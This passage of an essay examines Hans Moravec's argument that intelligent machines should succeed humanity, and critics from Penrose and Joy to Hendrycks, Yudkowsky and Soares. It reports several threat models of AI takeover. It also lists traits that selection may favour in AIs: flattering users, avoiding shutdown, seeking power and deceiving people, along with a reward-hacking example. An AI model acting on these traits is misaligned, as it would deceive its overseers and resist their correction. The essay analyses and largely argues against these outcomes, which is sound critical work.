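There is a reasonable case for taking the phrase "mind children" literally. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New Yorker, understood Moravec to be asking us to change how we classify living things, with machines as a new branch on the tree of life. People already treat ancestry as more than a matter of genes. Adopted children are their parents' children, and Moravec himself had two stepchildren and no biological ones. The share of DNA inherited from any one ancestor also shrinks quickly over generations. An ancestor twenty generations back supplied, on average, about a millionth of a living person's DNA, but that person may still speak the ancestor's language and live under laws the ancestor would recognise. By this measure, a robot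 that had learned human languages, mathematics and history would share more with us than we share genetically with most of our ancestors.

But human culture has also produced nerve gas and computer viruses. A graduate student wrote the program that stopped computing at many American universities in 1988, and nobody thought of it as an heir. So descent alone doesn't justify giving anything up. A stepchild or a student is an heir because they have taken on something their elders care about and will look after it, so the argument depends heavily on the machines' values.

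### Whether they would keep our values

Moravec expected the machines to begin with our values because they would have no other source. He told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from us, and that their goals and methods would be imitations of ours. One of his examples is a robot that handles a fragile object carefully because its owner would be angry if it broke. The AI of the 2020s strongly supports his prediction, since it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and can discuss loyalty or grief better than many people can.

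However, a machine could understand a value without acting on it, as a confidence trickster understands loyalty. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that even a machine with most human values might not make a future worth having. He argued that human value has many parts, and that losing even one of certain parts could ruin everything. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all our values but no dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything.

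Suppose ten of our values are essential in this way, and each has a 95% chance of surviving the handover from people to machines. The chance that all ten survive is then 60%. If the machines hand over to their own successors, with the same odds for each value, the chance falls to 8% after five handovers in total.

Yudkowsky may have exaggerated. A civilisation without music or humour would have lost a great deal, but few people would call it worthless if its members loved each other and were curious about the world. Nobody has shown how many human values are essential in his sense, and the figures above depend entirely on that number, though his argument needs only a few. One question in Gwern's (2026) *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list written partly by AI models, is whether people like Yudkowsky are "defending value, defending primates, or confusing the two". Judging by this essay,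 he was defending value, since he asked for heirs that inherit human morals in detail but did not require them to have human bodies.

Moravec himself expected the machines' constitutions to drift as they competed and redesigned themselves. If they do, shared values at the start guarantee little about what comes later. He had also written that human concerns would eventually matter to vast machine minds about as much as the concerns of bacteria matter to us, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same minds will carry on what we care about.

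The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, was alarmed by how calmly Moravec viewed natural selection among programs that no human controlled. Penrose wrote that selection in biology at least had billions of years of practice, and he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a similar process in computers. He probably gave biology too much credit, since those billions of years of selection also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive.

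Moravec could reply that human values have always changed. A Roman senator would be appalled to find slavery illegal and women in parliament, and hardly anyone today thinks his objections should have stopped us. But the people who made those changes still felt pity and shame much as the Romans did, and they persuaded their opponents by appealing to those feelings. Yudkowsky answers that a change is an improvement only by some standard. For now the relevant standard exists only in human brains, and machines that lost it would be under no pressure to find it again.

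Moravec's boredom with human life gave him a motive for wanting something new. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and promised far more interesting stories. But whether stories are interesting depends on the audience. Boredom is the value in Yudkowsky's main example, and heirs who lacked it would have no reason to tell new stories.

### How children replace their parents

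When Platt objected that the machines would cause our demise, Moravec answered that they would be a continuation of us. In his view, they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

Children outlive their parents, but they don't usually cause their parents' deaths. Parents die because they age, and they would age just as fast without children. If a son and daughter turned their parents out of the family home because they could make better use of the space, people would call it abuse, even if the children were cleverer and had a great future ahead of them. Parents can also normally look forward to grandchildren, whereas no humans come after the people Moravec's machines replace.

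Moravec's answer is that humans would retire in comfort. Suppose the pension works and everyone lives a full, comfortable life, but women have about one child each, so each generation is half the size of the one before. (South Korea's birth rate has been lower than that since 2018.) The human population would fall from 8 billion to a single person after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, without anyone dying early or losing a home. In this case the comparison with parents holds up fairly well, and someone who still objected would have to explain why it matters that people continue to be born.

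Moravec also described outcomes that don't fit the comparison with parents growing old while their children do well. In a free market, robot companies outbid living people for food and land. In the longer run, machines from space take the Earth for themselves. Even when describing the retirement, he wrote only that *some* children "can be convinced to care for elderly parents". Human children at least have instincts and memories that incline them to do so. Somebody would have to build any such inclination into a machine correctly.

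As a further consolation, Moravec told Platt that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are, because they would be able to trace atomic events backwards in time and reconstruct everyone who had ever lived. Penrose had already rejected this idea, which he found in *Mind Children*, as "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power could make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. If two different pasts lead to presents that no instrument can tell apart, a computer cannot work out which past occurred. A machine could perhaps make someone who resembled a dead person and had plausible memories, but it would be better to leave the living alone.

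### Disasters that machines could survive

Even someone who doesn't care about machine heirs might want protection against an asteroid. Moravec's argument here is sound, though limited. Everyone alive lives on or very near one planet, and machines could spread to places where no single event could reach them all. He wrote in 1978 that the bigger and more diverse our offspring are, the better they will be at detecting and dealing with whatever comes. In 1995 he gave Platt much the same list of dangers, adding ice ages and dropping alien invaders.

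But natural disasters on this scale are very rare. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural causes have about a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given century. At that rate, waiting a thousand years before building successors would carry about a one in 1,000 chance of extinction from natural causes. Such a disaster will come "sooner or later", but that is a bad reason to hurry. Human-made dangers are much more urgent, and Ord thought AI was the largest of them, with a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's prospects this century. If he was even roughly right, building the successors Moravec recommended would be far more dangerous than the natural disasters they were meant to survive.

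The risk of disasters also justifies less than Moravec wanted. A robot colony in the asteroid belt would survive the destruction of the Earth whether or not robots had first replaced the people living there. It could store human genomes and minds and, as Moravec himself suggested, bring people back afterwards. This is a reason to build capable machines and spread them widely, which is compatible with people going on indefinitely. To justify replacement, he would have to show that machines strong enough to deal with a deadly surprise could not also leave people alone. His forecasts about competition suggest something like this, but then the argument depends on those forecasts, and the risk of disasters adds no support.

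### Who agreed to it

Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said, starting to sound impatient. He added that they should enjoy it, because the wealth would be astronomical, and that nobody would have to take part. People could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one that can also reason. He said he was only suggesting "that we give people a choice".

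This argument has some merit. People adopted the car and the telephone without a vote, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would have stopped both. Someone who refuses a useful machine because of what it might lead to in a century has no obvious right to refuse it on behalf of their neighbours.

Still, a customer who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to the end of the human race. The buyer gets all the benefit and bears about one eight-billionth of whatever harm the purchase does to humanity. Everyone could therefore have a good reason to buy a robot, even if nobody wanted the world that all the purchases together would produce. People who never bought one, or were too young to, would live in that world too. Moravec also says that the most advanced robots will love their owners and talk them out of wishes the robots consider unwise, which could include a wish to stop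 using robots.

Earlier in the same conversation he had put it quite differently, saying that progress "is inflicted on people" in the way natural evolution is, and that people such as himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". If that is true, choosing between robots can affect people's position during the change but can't prevent it. A blunter question on Gwern's list is whether we have the right to create a species that will inevitably dispose of us. Moravec never suggested putting the decision to voters, although he trusted them to run the retirement that would follow.

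### Two early readers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had left Nazi Germany with his family as a boy. According to Platt, he complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reported the complaint in one sentence without Weizenbaum's reasons, and Moravec does not respond to it directly in the published interview.

As it stands, the comparison with Hitler's book is unfair. Hitler singled out particular people as enemies, while Moravec bore nobody any ill will and wanted everyone to have a pension. He was so gentle that he refused to drive, because controlling so much dangerous mass made him uneasy. But Weizenbaum had spent much of his career warning that scientists excuse themselves by treating technology as a force of nature, and the boulder is a good example. The advice to leave when we can no longer contribute also has an ugly history when other people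 decide who contributes. Moravec's version is less sinister because he applied it to all of humanity, himself included, but that doesn't make it a good rule.

By contrast, Moravec's old supervisor raised no objection to the replacement of humanity when he read the manuscript. McCarthy (1986), in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, advised Harvard University Press to publish it because it had so many interesting ideas, though he found only some of them convincing. He thought the computer history dull, corrected the mathematics of matrix multiplication, and asked for a longer chapter on personal identity. His main complaint about the speculation was that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers "involve wishful thinking", and that Moravec hadn't sufficiently acknowledged this.

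A publisher's reader has a narrow job, so McCarthy's silence is weak evidence that he approved. It does suggest that in 1986 an eminent AI researcher could take the prospect as one more piece of futurism, worth a fee. ("I'll take the cash," he added in a postscript.)

### What inevitability can justify

Penrose noticed that Moravec asked readers to accept the "inevitability" of a computer takeover as something desirable. But something inevitable can still be bad. Ageing has been inevitable throughout human history, and doctors have rightly continued to treat its effects. People easily confuse inevitability with desirability because they often feel better about something they can't change if they learn to like it.

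It is also unclear how much Moravec thought was inevitable. In the synopsis of *Robot* he calls the development of intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, but on extinction he writes only that the machines "could" displace us. He told Platt that his projection was at least 50% probable. In the same interview he offered European unemployment as an early sign. He believed it had reached about 15% and said that "essentially this will never reverse", but the European Union's rate was about 6% in 2024.

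Even if Moravec was right that machines will inevitably replace humanity, that would not be a reason to help them. If nothing people do can affect the outcome, his advice to give the machines every advantage is pointless, because they will succeed without it. If the advice does make a difference, then people can affect the outcome, and they need to know whether that outcome is good before they help.

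A milder version of the premise, that machines are very likely to surpass us, is more useful. It is a reason to spend less effort on stopping them and more on deciding what they will be like. Moravec seems to have agreed, since he told Platt that crafting the machines and the laws controlling them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". That remark implies that people can influence the outcome, which fits badly with bowing out.

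### If the heirs are not conscious

All five premises could be true of machines that feel nothing. Such machines might descend from our culture, pursue the goals we gave them and outlast the Sun. Most people who find Moravec's future attractive assume that the machines will be able to enjoy it.

In his 1990 review, Penrose set out three views of machine consciousness. According to "strong AI", which Moravec took almost for granted, any sufficiently elaborate computation of the right kind is conscious, whatever hardware it runs on. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer might reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. Penrose himself thought that the brain does something no computation can reproduce, so computers will never have real insight and people will stay in charge. He admitted that if strong AI were correct, people would have to face a future like the one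 Moravec described. If Searle were correct, and people gave up their authority and their bodies, consciousness on Earth would end up "being ruled by insentient robots".

Penrose's own view was the most reassuring, but it has held up the worst. AI systems now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, so apparently they either have insight or don't need it. The remaining choice is between strong AI and Searle's view, and it matters far more to the argument for accepting replacement.

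The philosopher Colin McGinn sided with Searle in his review of *Robot* for The New York Times. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, complained that McGinn had called Searle's "Chinese Room" argument "devastating". In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer that follows rules doesn't understand anything either.

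Moravec replied that Searle was looking for the understanding in the wrong place. A person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. The understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on those notes, and the person would be only one part of the system. (At one step a second, 50,000 years is about 1.6 trillion steps, a sixtieth of what Moravec thought a whole brain does in a second.) Searle's answer to this kind of reply was to let the person memorise the rules and the notes. The whole system would then be inside one head, he argued, and the person would still understand no Chinese. But it is hard to know what to make of anyone who could memorise that much, and Moravec's figure is a good reason to distrust our intuitions here.

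A second letter, written about a book review by Searle, goes further. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, tried to explain where an inner life comes from:

1. We find it useful to attribute beliefs and feelings to other people, and we could do the same with a machine that behaved as they do.
2. One of the abilities we would attribute to such a machine is the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings.
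3. A machine with that ability can apply it to itself, whether or not anyone is watching.

Moravec thought this self-attribution gives a mind, biological or electronic, "an intrinsic life" in its own eyes. The idea is ingenious, but a one-line program can print "I am in pain" without being in pain. A self-attribution is evidence of an inner life only if it is true, and the three steps don't explain what would make it true.

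His view also had a consequence that most philosophers found absurd. If consciousness depends on interpreting a pattern in the right way, then the moving particles of a rock contain a mind under some interpretation, however contrived. The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this as a reason to give up the theory. Moravec accepted the conclusion, and argued that we can't interact with the minds in rocks because the interpretations needed are too complicated for us to perform.

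Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, sees a problem for the rest of the book and asks why anyone should turn the universe into a mind if everything already has one. On Moravec's theory the machines would certainly be conscious, but so would the asteroids they were made from, so consciousness could no longer be a reason to prefer a future full of machines to one full of rubble.

There are more moderate positions. John Maynard Smith, reviewing Penrose's book for The New York Review of Books, thought it plausible that any computer "formally similar to a brain" would be conscious. Searle replied in a letter to the magazine that he had never ruled out consciousness in transistors. He held only that a conscious machine would need whatever causal powers let brains produce consciousness, and that nobody yet knew what these were. Neither test is easy to apply to machines built differently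 from brains. Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes AI is already conscious. Many researchers disagree with him.

Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious is a stronger reason against accepting replacement than against building intelligent machines. Someone who wrongly treats an unconscious machine as conscious can correct the mistake later, but if humanity is replaced by machines that feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake.

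### Retirement and uploading

Moravec did not expect people to disappear as soon as the machines surpassed them. The pension scheme was supposed to give everyone alive, and probably many generations after them, a rich and protected life. Those who wanted more could move their minds into computers and keep up with the machines. In the 1978 essay he introduced this option "for the egomaniacs among us", since everyone else could be content to leave culture as their legacy. He also considered genetic engineering, but rejected it because it amounted to building robots out of protein, which breaks down when it is too hot or too cold.

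These two provisions answer many of the objections. Someone who can choose between a long, comfortable life and a place among the machines has not lost much to them, as long as the choice stays open. But uploading can moderate the replacement only if it works, and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles doubted that it would. She opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with the robot surgeon in *Mind Children*, a roboticist's dream that struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body, or that it would stay the same in a completely different medium. Hayles traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers began to define information as a pattern independent of the material that carries it. Telephone companies found this simplification useful, but others came to treat it as a fact about people.

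Moravec had conceded part of this years before Hayles's book came out. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the uploads are no longer human once competition has removed every trace of their bodies. He and Hayles therefore agreed that the body shapes the mind, but disagreed about whether losing the body is something to regret.

Hayles also thought that Moravec was less radical than he seemed. In her view, the person who chooses to move into a computer and live forever is still the self-possessed individual of liberal philosophy, with greater powers. She wanted people to use information technology without dreaming of unlimited power or bodiless immortality, and to accept that human beings are finite. Her criticism fits the surgeon's patient better than the rest of Moravec's work, where individuals trade memories until hardly anything is left of them. Moravec also began by accepting death, but he accepted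 it on behalf of the whole species, while Hayles was describing how mortal people might go on living.

The retirement depends on people being able to write its rules into the machines. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Moravec at 77, suggests that he no longer believes they can. He said AI was developing broadly as he had predicted, but admitted one important mistake. He had expected advanced machines to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions, whereas today's neural networks learn their abilities from data, and nobody can fully control what they become. He still regarded replacement as a natural succession, with nothing evil about it, because no species lasts for ever. But this time he allowed that it might end in an Oedipal conflict, named after the Greek myth in which Oedipus kills his father.

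## Why writers on AI risk argue against Moravec

Moravec had harsh critics before anyone called AI risk a field. The reviewer Poovan Murugesan thought him "a loose cannon of fast ideas", according to Elon University's archive of predictions from the early 1990s. These critics mostly treated him as an eccentric, but the programmer Bill Joy took Moravec's forecast seriously and presented it as a warning in an April 2000 essay in Wired magazine.

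### Bill Joy and the Unabomber

Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written much of Berkeley Unix, an operating system used in building the internet. In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described a future in which machines do everything better than people, and Joy saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage's author, identified only on the next page, was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years.

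Kaczynski described two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until the others died out. A kind-hearted elite would feed everyone else, give them hobbies, and treat their unhappiness as an illness. Kaczynski wrote that these people might be happy but would have become domestic animals.

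Joy came across *Robot* at about the same time and found it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". He quoted its paragraphs about South American marsupials, robot companies that outbid people for the necessities of life, and taxes that might support people for a while.

The two arguments are less alike than Joy suggested. Neither requires a villain, but Kaczynski's people lose control because they depend on the machines, while Moravec's lose their livelihood because they can't pay. The arguments are closer on a point Joy did not mention. The life Kaczynski's kind-hearted elite would provide, which he called domestication, is almost the same as the retirement Moravec described, in which people would receive a pension and companies would steer them as adults steer toddlers.

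Joy acknowledged Moravec's safeguards but made them seem minor. He quoted the tax and mentioned laws requiring robots to be "nice", with a footnote on Asimov's three laws. He left out the votes reserved for humans, the company law built into each machine's motives, the antitrust rules and the duty of law-abiding companies to stop outlaws. He also quoted Moravec on how dangerous a person could be after becoming "an unbounded superintelligent robot", without mentioning the exile rule meant to deal with such people. Someone who had read only Joy's essay would think Moravec had noticed these dangers but wasn't concerned about them.

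Still, Joy's summary of Moravec's view, that "humans clearly face extinction", is fair. Moravec had called his own arrangement unstable, and in 1995, when describing cyberspace expanding toward Earth, he added, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", a remark preserved by Elon University. Joy's more serious omission is Moravec's reason for staying calm. Joy denied that robots would be our children in any sense, but never told his readers that Moravec had based his case on the claim that they would be.

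### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge.

He considered and rejected two ways to escape the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who went. Defensive shields, such as tiny machines that hunt down harmful ones, might attack living things by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He settled on what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks,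 and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations. He admitted that companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy.

His model was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international ban of 1972. The example is weaker than he thought, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Giving up biological weapons also cost companies very little, since there was almost no commercial market for them.

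Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would need a nearly totalitarian state and would leave the work to people who ignored the law. He preferred narrow bans, for example on machines able to copy themselves in the wild, together with better defences. He was encouraged by the example of computer viruses, which antivirus software has kept to a tolerable nuisance. But Joy had already pointed out that a computer virus at worst disables machines and networks. Defences against plagues would have to be more reliable, because even one failure a year would be too many.

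John Seely Brown, then the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his argument. They pointed out that genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until consumers turned against them. This is a good reply to anyone, including Moravec, who thinks technology advances by itself. But it also supports Joy's case, since a public that can resist a technology might be able to relinquish one. The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar point in 2003, noting that biologists had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the following year, without giving up the science.

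These critics disputed Joy's fears and his remedy. None argued that human extinction would be acceptable, so they left his disagreement with Moravec largely unexamined.

### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives Moravec's kind of competition its most detailed modern treatment and reaches the opposite verdict. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. His argument has two premises:

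1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and have no motive to cooperate with people.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AIs will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AIs will vary, because an army, a bank and a family want different things from them. New AIs will resemble old ones, because developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate successful products. Some kinds will also spread more than others. AIs that design their successors might go through many generations in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

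Hendrycks thinks competition will take away much of people's ability to choose safe AIs. In his story, a company at first checks everything its advertising AI writes. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, and then it replaces detailed instructions with a vague goal. Eventually it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors that don't. Some companies also relax the rules, from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law".

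The relaxed rule might spread if breaking the law is profitable on average. Suppose an AI can sometimes gain 50 units by breaking the law, with a 10% chance of a 200-unit fine. It gains 30 units on average each time, so its owner grows slightly faster than a law-abiding rival. With a fine of 600, it would lose 10 units on average, and selection would favour the law-abiding AI. But if the AI then became clever enough to halve its chance of getting caught, it would gain 20 units on average, and selection would favour lawbreaking again.

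Hendrycks expects several traits to spread in this way:

- **Seeming useful.** People reward answers they believe are right, so an AI can do well by telling them what they want to hear.
- **Avoiding shutdown.** An AI woven into a company's daily work is harder to switch off than one that stands apart, and so it is more likely to survive.
- **Gaining power.** Money and influence help with almost any task, including the tasks that owners assign.
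- **Deceiving people.** An AI that can hide a broken rule has more options than one that can't.

None of this requires malice. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke intends nothing, but flukes that have this effect on ants leave more descendants.

His main evidence that competition already erodes safety is the history of AI. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned, first to play games and then to write, and acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or noticed. This change also did away with the readable modules that Moravec's safeguards depended on. But competition only partly explains the change, because neural networks could do things that nobody knew how to program by hand. A laboratory with no rivals would probably have adopted them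 too.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

Animals often help each other, and Hendrycks examines whether the same causes would make AIs help us. One cause is reciprocity, as in tit for tat, but it works only while people have something to offer AIs. AIs might cooperate with one another and still ignore us, much as people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

Kinship is the most interesting case because Moravec called the machines our children. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings share half their genes, so a gene for helping them spreads if they gain more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks argues that AIs are too different from people for our survival to help them spread their own information, and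 that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. He states Hamilton's inequality backwards, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Moravec could answer that our kinship with AIs is cultural, but even then it would explain why we might make sacrifices for them better than why they would look after us. Selection favours parents who make sacrifices for their young, because the young carry the inheritance forward. Offspring gain much less by making sacrifices for parents who will have no more children.

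Groups that cooperate can also outcompete groups that don't, but this favours groups of AIs over mixed groups once people contribute nothing. Finally, moral insight might lead AIs to treat people well. Hendrycks replies that this would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AIs would choose to follow. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to maximize happiness might decide that people take up too much space.

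Hendrycks also argues that those who welcome AI successors confuse evolution with progress, and that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AIs as well. Arms races waste resources and leave nobody better off, so our "rightful heirs" might inherit endless conflict. This is a serious problem for Moravec, who approved of the Exes while predicting that they would eat each other. Hendrycks also sees no need to hurry, since even on the enthusiasts' own terms a year's delay would lose a few galaxies at most. Ord put the loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe per year, so a century of caution would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in 50 million.

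In this passage he criticises Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. The criticism also applies to Moravec, whom he does not mention there.

### Remedies and objections

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of safeguard. The first is better training objectives, which are hard to write. For example, one AI learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. The second works inside the AI, through methods for inspecting its plans and something like a conscience that can stop it from doing harm. The third is institutions, including regulators and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that restrains selfish ones. He expects every safeguard to have holes and hopes that each layer will cover holes in the others.

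Hendrycks's proposal resembles Moravec's retirement plan. Both would build motives into machines, enforce laws and have well-behaved machines police the rest. They differ mainly about how long the arrangement should last. Moravec saw it as a way to make people comfortable until machines replaced them, while Hendrycks wants to prevent that replacement.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich published the most direct reply, "The Selfish Machine?", in 2024. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but think it looks more like domestication. Breeders can select for obedience, and the market rewards it. Tameness has done dogs no harm, since they number in the hundreds of millions, compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become very dangerous if they went feral and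 reproduced without human supervision. Moravec draws the same line between tame and wild machines.

Domestication is a good objection to the claim that competition must produce selfish AIs, but it is only partly reassuring. Breeders select for the traits they notice, and those who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, people who pick the most agreeable chatbot may get one that flatters them.

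The word "selfish" is also a problem, because Hendrycks uses it for any behaviour that spreads an AI's information, often at others' expense. He says an AI that puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable ones. A popular combine harvester is also selfish in this sense. Selection will almost certainly favour this kind of selfishness, but it doesn't follow that the winners will have no motive to cooperate with people. That claim depends on the traits in his list, and on whether inspectors and customers can detect them.

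### A danger that needs only one machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have a different fear. According to Huxiu, Yudkowsky belonged to the circle that discussed Moravec's questions on mailing lists in the 1990s. At the time, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, because he believed a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right. He later decided this was a terrible mistake.

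*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Soares, starts from how developers make modern AI. They repeatedly adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, rather than writing its goals, and nobody can read a goal from the result. Because training rewards behaviour, the AI may end up wanting something that merely went along with the rewarded behaviour. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that led them to energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might come to prefer some strange substitute for pleased users once it had the power to make one.

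Such an AI could use the matter and energy that keep people alive without hating anyone, and it would have a reason to stop people from building a rival with other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would succeed if it were much more intelligent than people. They use evolution to illustrate how training goes wrong, but their argument requires only one such AI and does not depend on machines competing or reproducing.

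Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is separate from the ones based on competition, because solving either problem could leave the other. If somebody learned to give an AI exactly the values its developers intended, Yudkowsky and Soares's central problem would be solved, but careless competitors could still build selfish AIs, as Hendrycks fears. A world authority that allowed only one AI project would largely stop competition, but that project could still produce a machine with goals nobody wanted.

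| | Moravec | Hendrycks | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people lose | Machines outbid and outgrow them | Competition favours selfish AIs | Training produces unintended goals |
| Machines needed | Many | Many | One |
| Response | Taxes and built-in law, then acceptance | Several layers of safeguards | A worldwide halt |

The halt they propose resembles Joy's relinquishment but has a clearer target, since governments would monitor large collections of advanced AI chips, which are easier to find than knowledge. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, had argued in 2023 that such alarm was unnecessary because training gives far more control than evolution had. Developers can see and change every number in a network, which is a real advantage, but that doesn't mean they understand what the numbers do.

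Yudkowsky named Moravec as an opponent in a 2021 essay about predicting AI from the computing power of brains. Yudkowsky's book with Soares bears on the weakest point in Moravec's case for succession, the assumption that the machines would start with our values because they learned from us. Moravec has since come to agree with them in part. In Huxiu's account of his 2026 interview, he points to ways neural networks already get around restrictions, and doubts that restricting them will work very well. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he concludes from this that people will have to make way whatever happens.

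### Sutton, Page and Faggella

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, is Moravec's closest intellectual heir. In "AI Succession", a 2023 talk for a conference in Shanghai, he quoted Moravec's advice to give the machines every advantage and bow out. He also asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

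Sutton goes further than Moravec in that respect, because Moravec's retirement plan for humans requires subservient machines. The 1995 Wired profile, in a passage kept by Elon University, compares the retired humans to slave owners "whose servants never complain". Sutton's objection therefore applies as much to the pension as to the human monopoly on votes.

Sutton gave his reasons in order when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025:

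1. Humanity has no single authority or shared view about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AIs or people enhanced by AI will inevitably succeed us. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent will gain power, is the weakest. The cleverest people rarely run countries, because power also depends on allies, property and law. Sutton could correctly reply that no human is as far above other humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees, and the step is more plausible for a gap of that size.

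Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as something alien and be horrified. This undermines Moravec's argument that people should stay calm because the machines are our children. If kinship is a matter of choice, someone who is horrified has no reason to choose it. Sutton also wanted change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a succession nobody can prevent.

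Page has published no comparable argument, so his view is known from other people's accounts. Hendrycks relies on the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Page argue with Elon Musk. According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people set digital minds free. Page also accused Musk of favouring his own species as a racist favours a race. The accusation is partly right, because a conscious machine's suffering would matter as much as anyone's. But people can fully respect another group's interests without agreeing to give it control.

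Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research company, is more demanding. He calls an AI a "worthy successor" only if it is so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it rule the future instead of humanity. He wants it to be conscious and to keep expanding "potentia", his term for all the abilities that living things can develop. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes this as a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, but leaves out Faggella's conditions. Faggella thinks an AI that failed them would be a disastrous successor, and he has called for international governance to slow the race to build a successor.

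Moravec set no such test. He assumed that the machines would be conscious and that competition would keep them interesting. Faggella's conditions are an improvement, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, and a company in a race has little reason to wait until somebody does. If a worthy successor had to compete and redesign itself, as Moravec's Exes do, its own successors could also be unworthy, so passing the test once would guarantee very little.

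### The dispute over successionism

By 2025 these views had become a public controversy. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then answered yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, treats the exchange as a sign of a wider ideology and compares that ideology's aims with those of the eugenicists. Hesitation is weak evidence, but Thiel then said he wants people to transform their whole bodies and become immortal.

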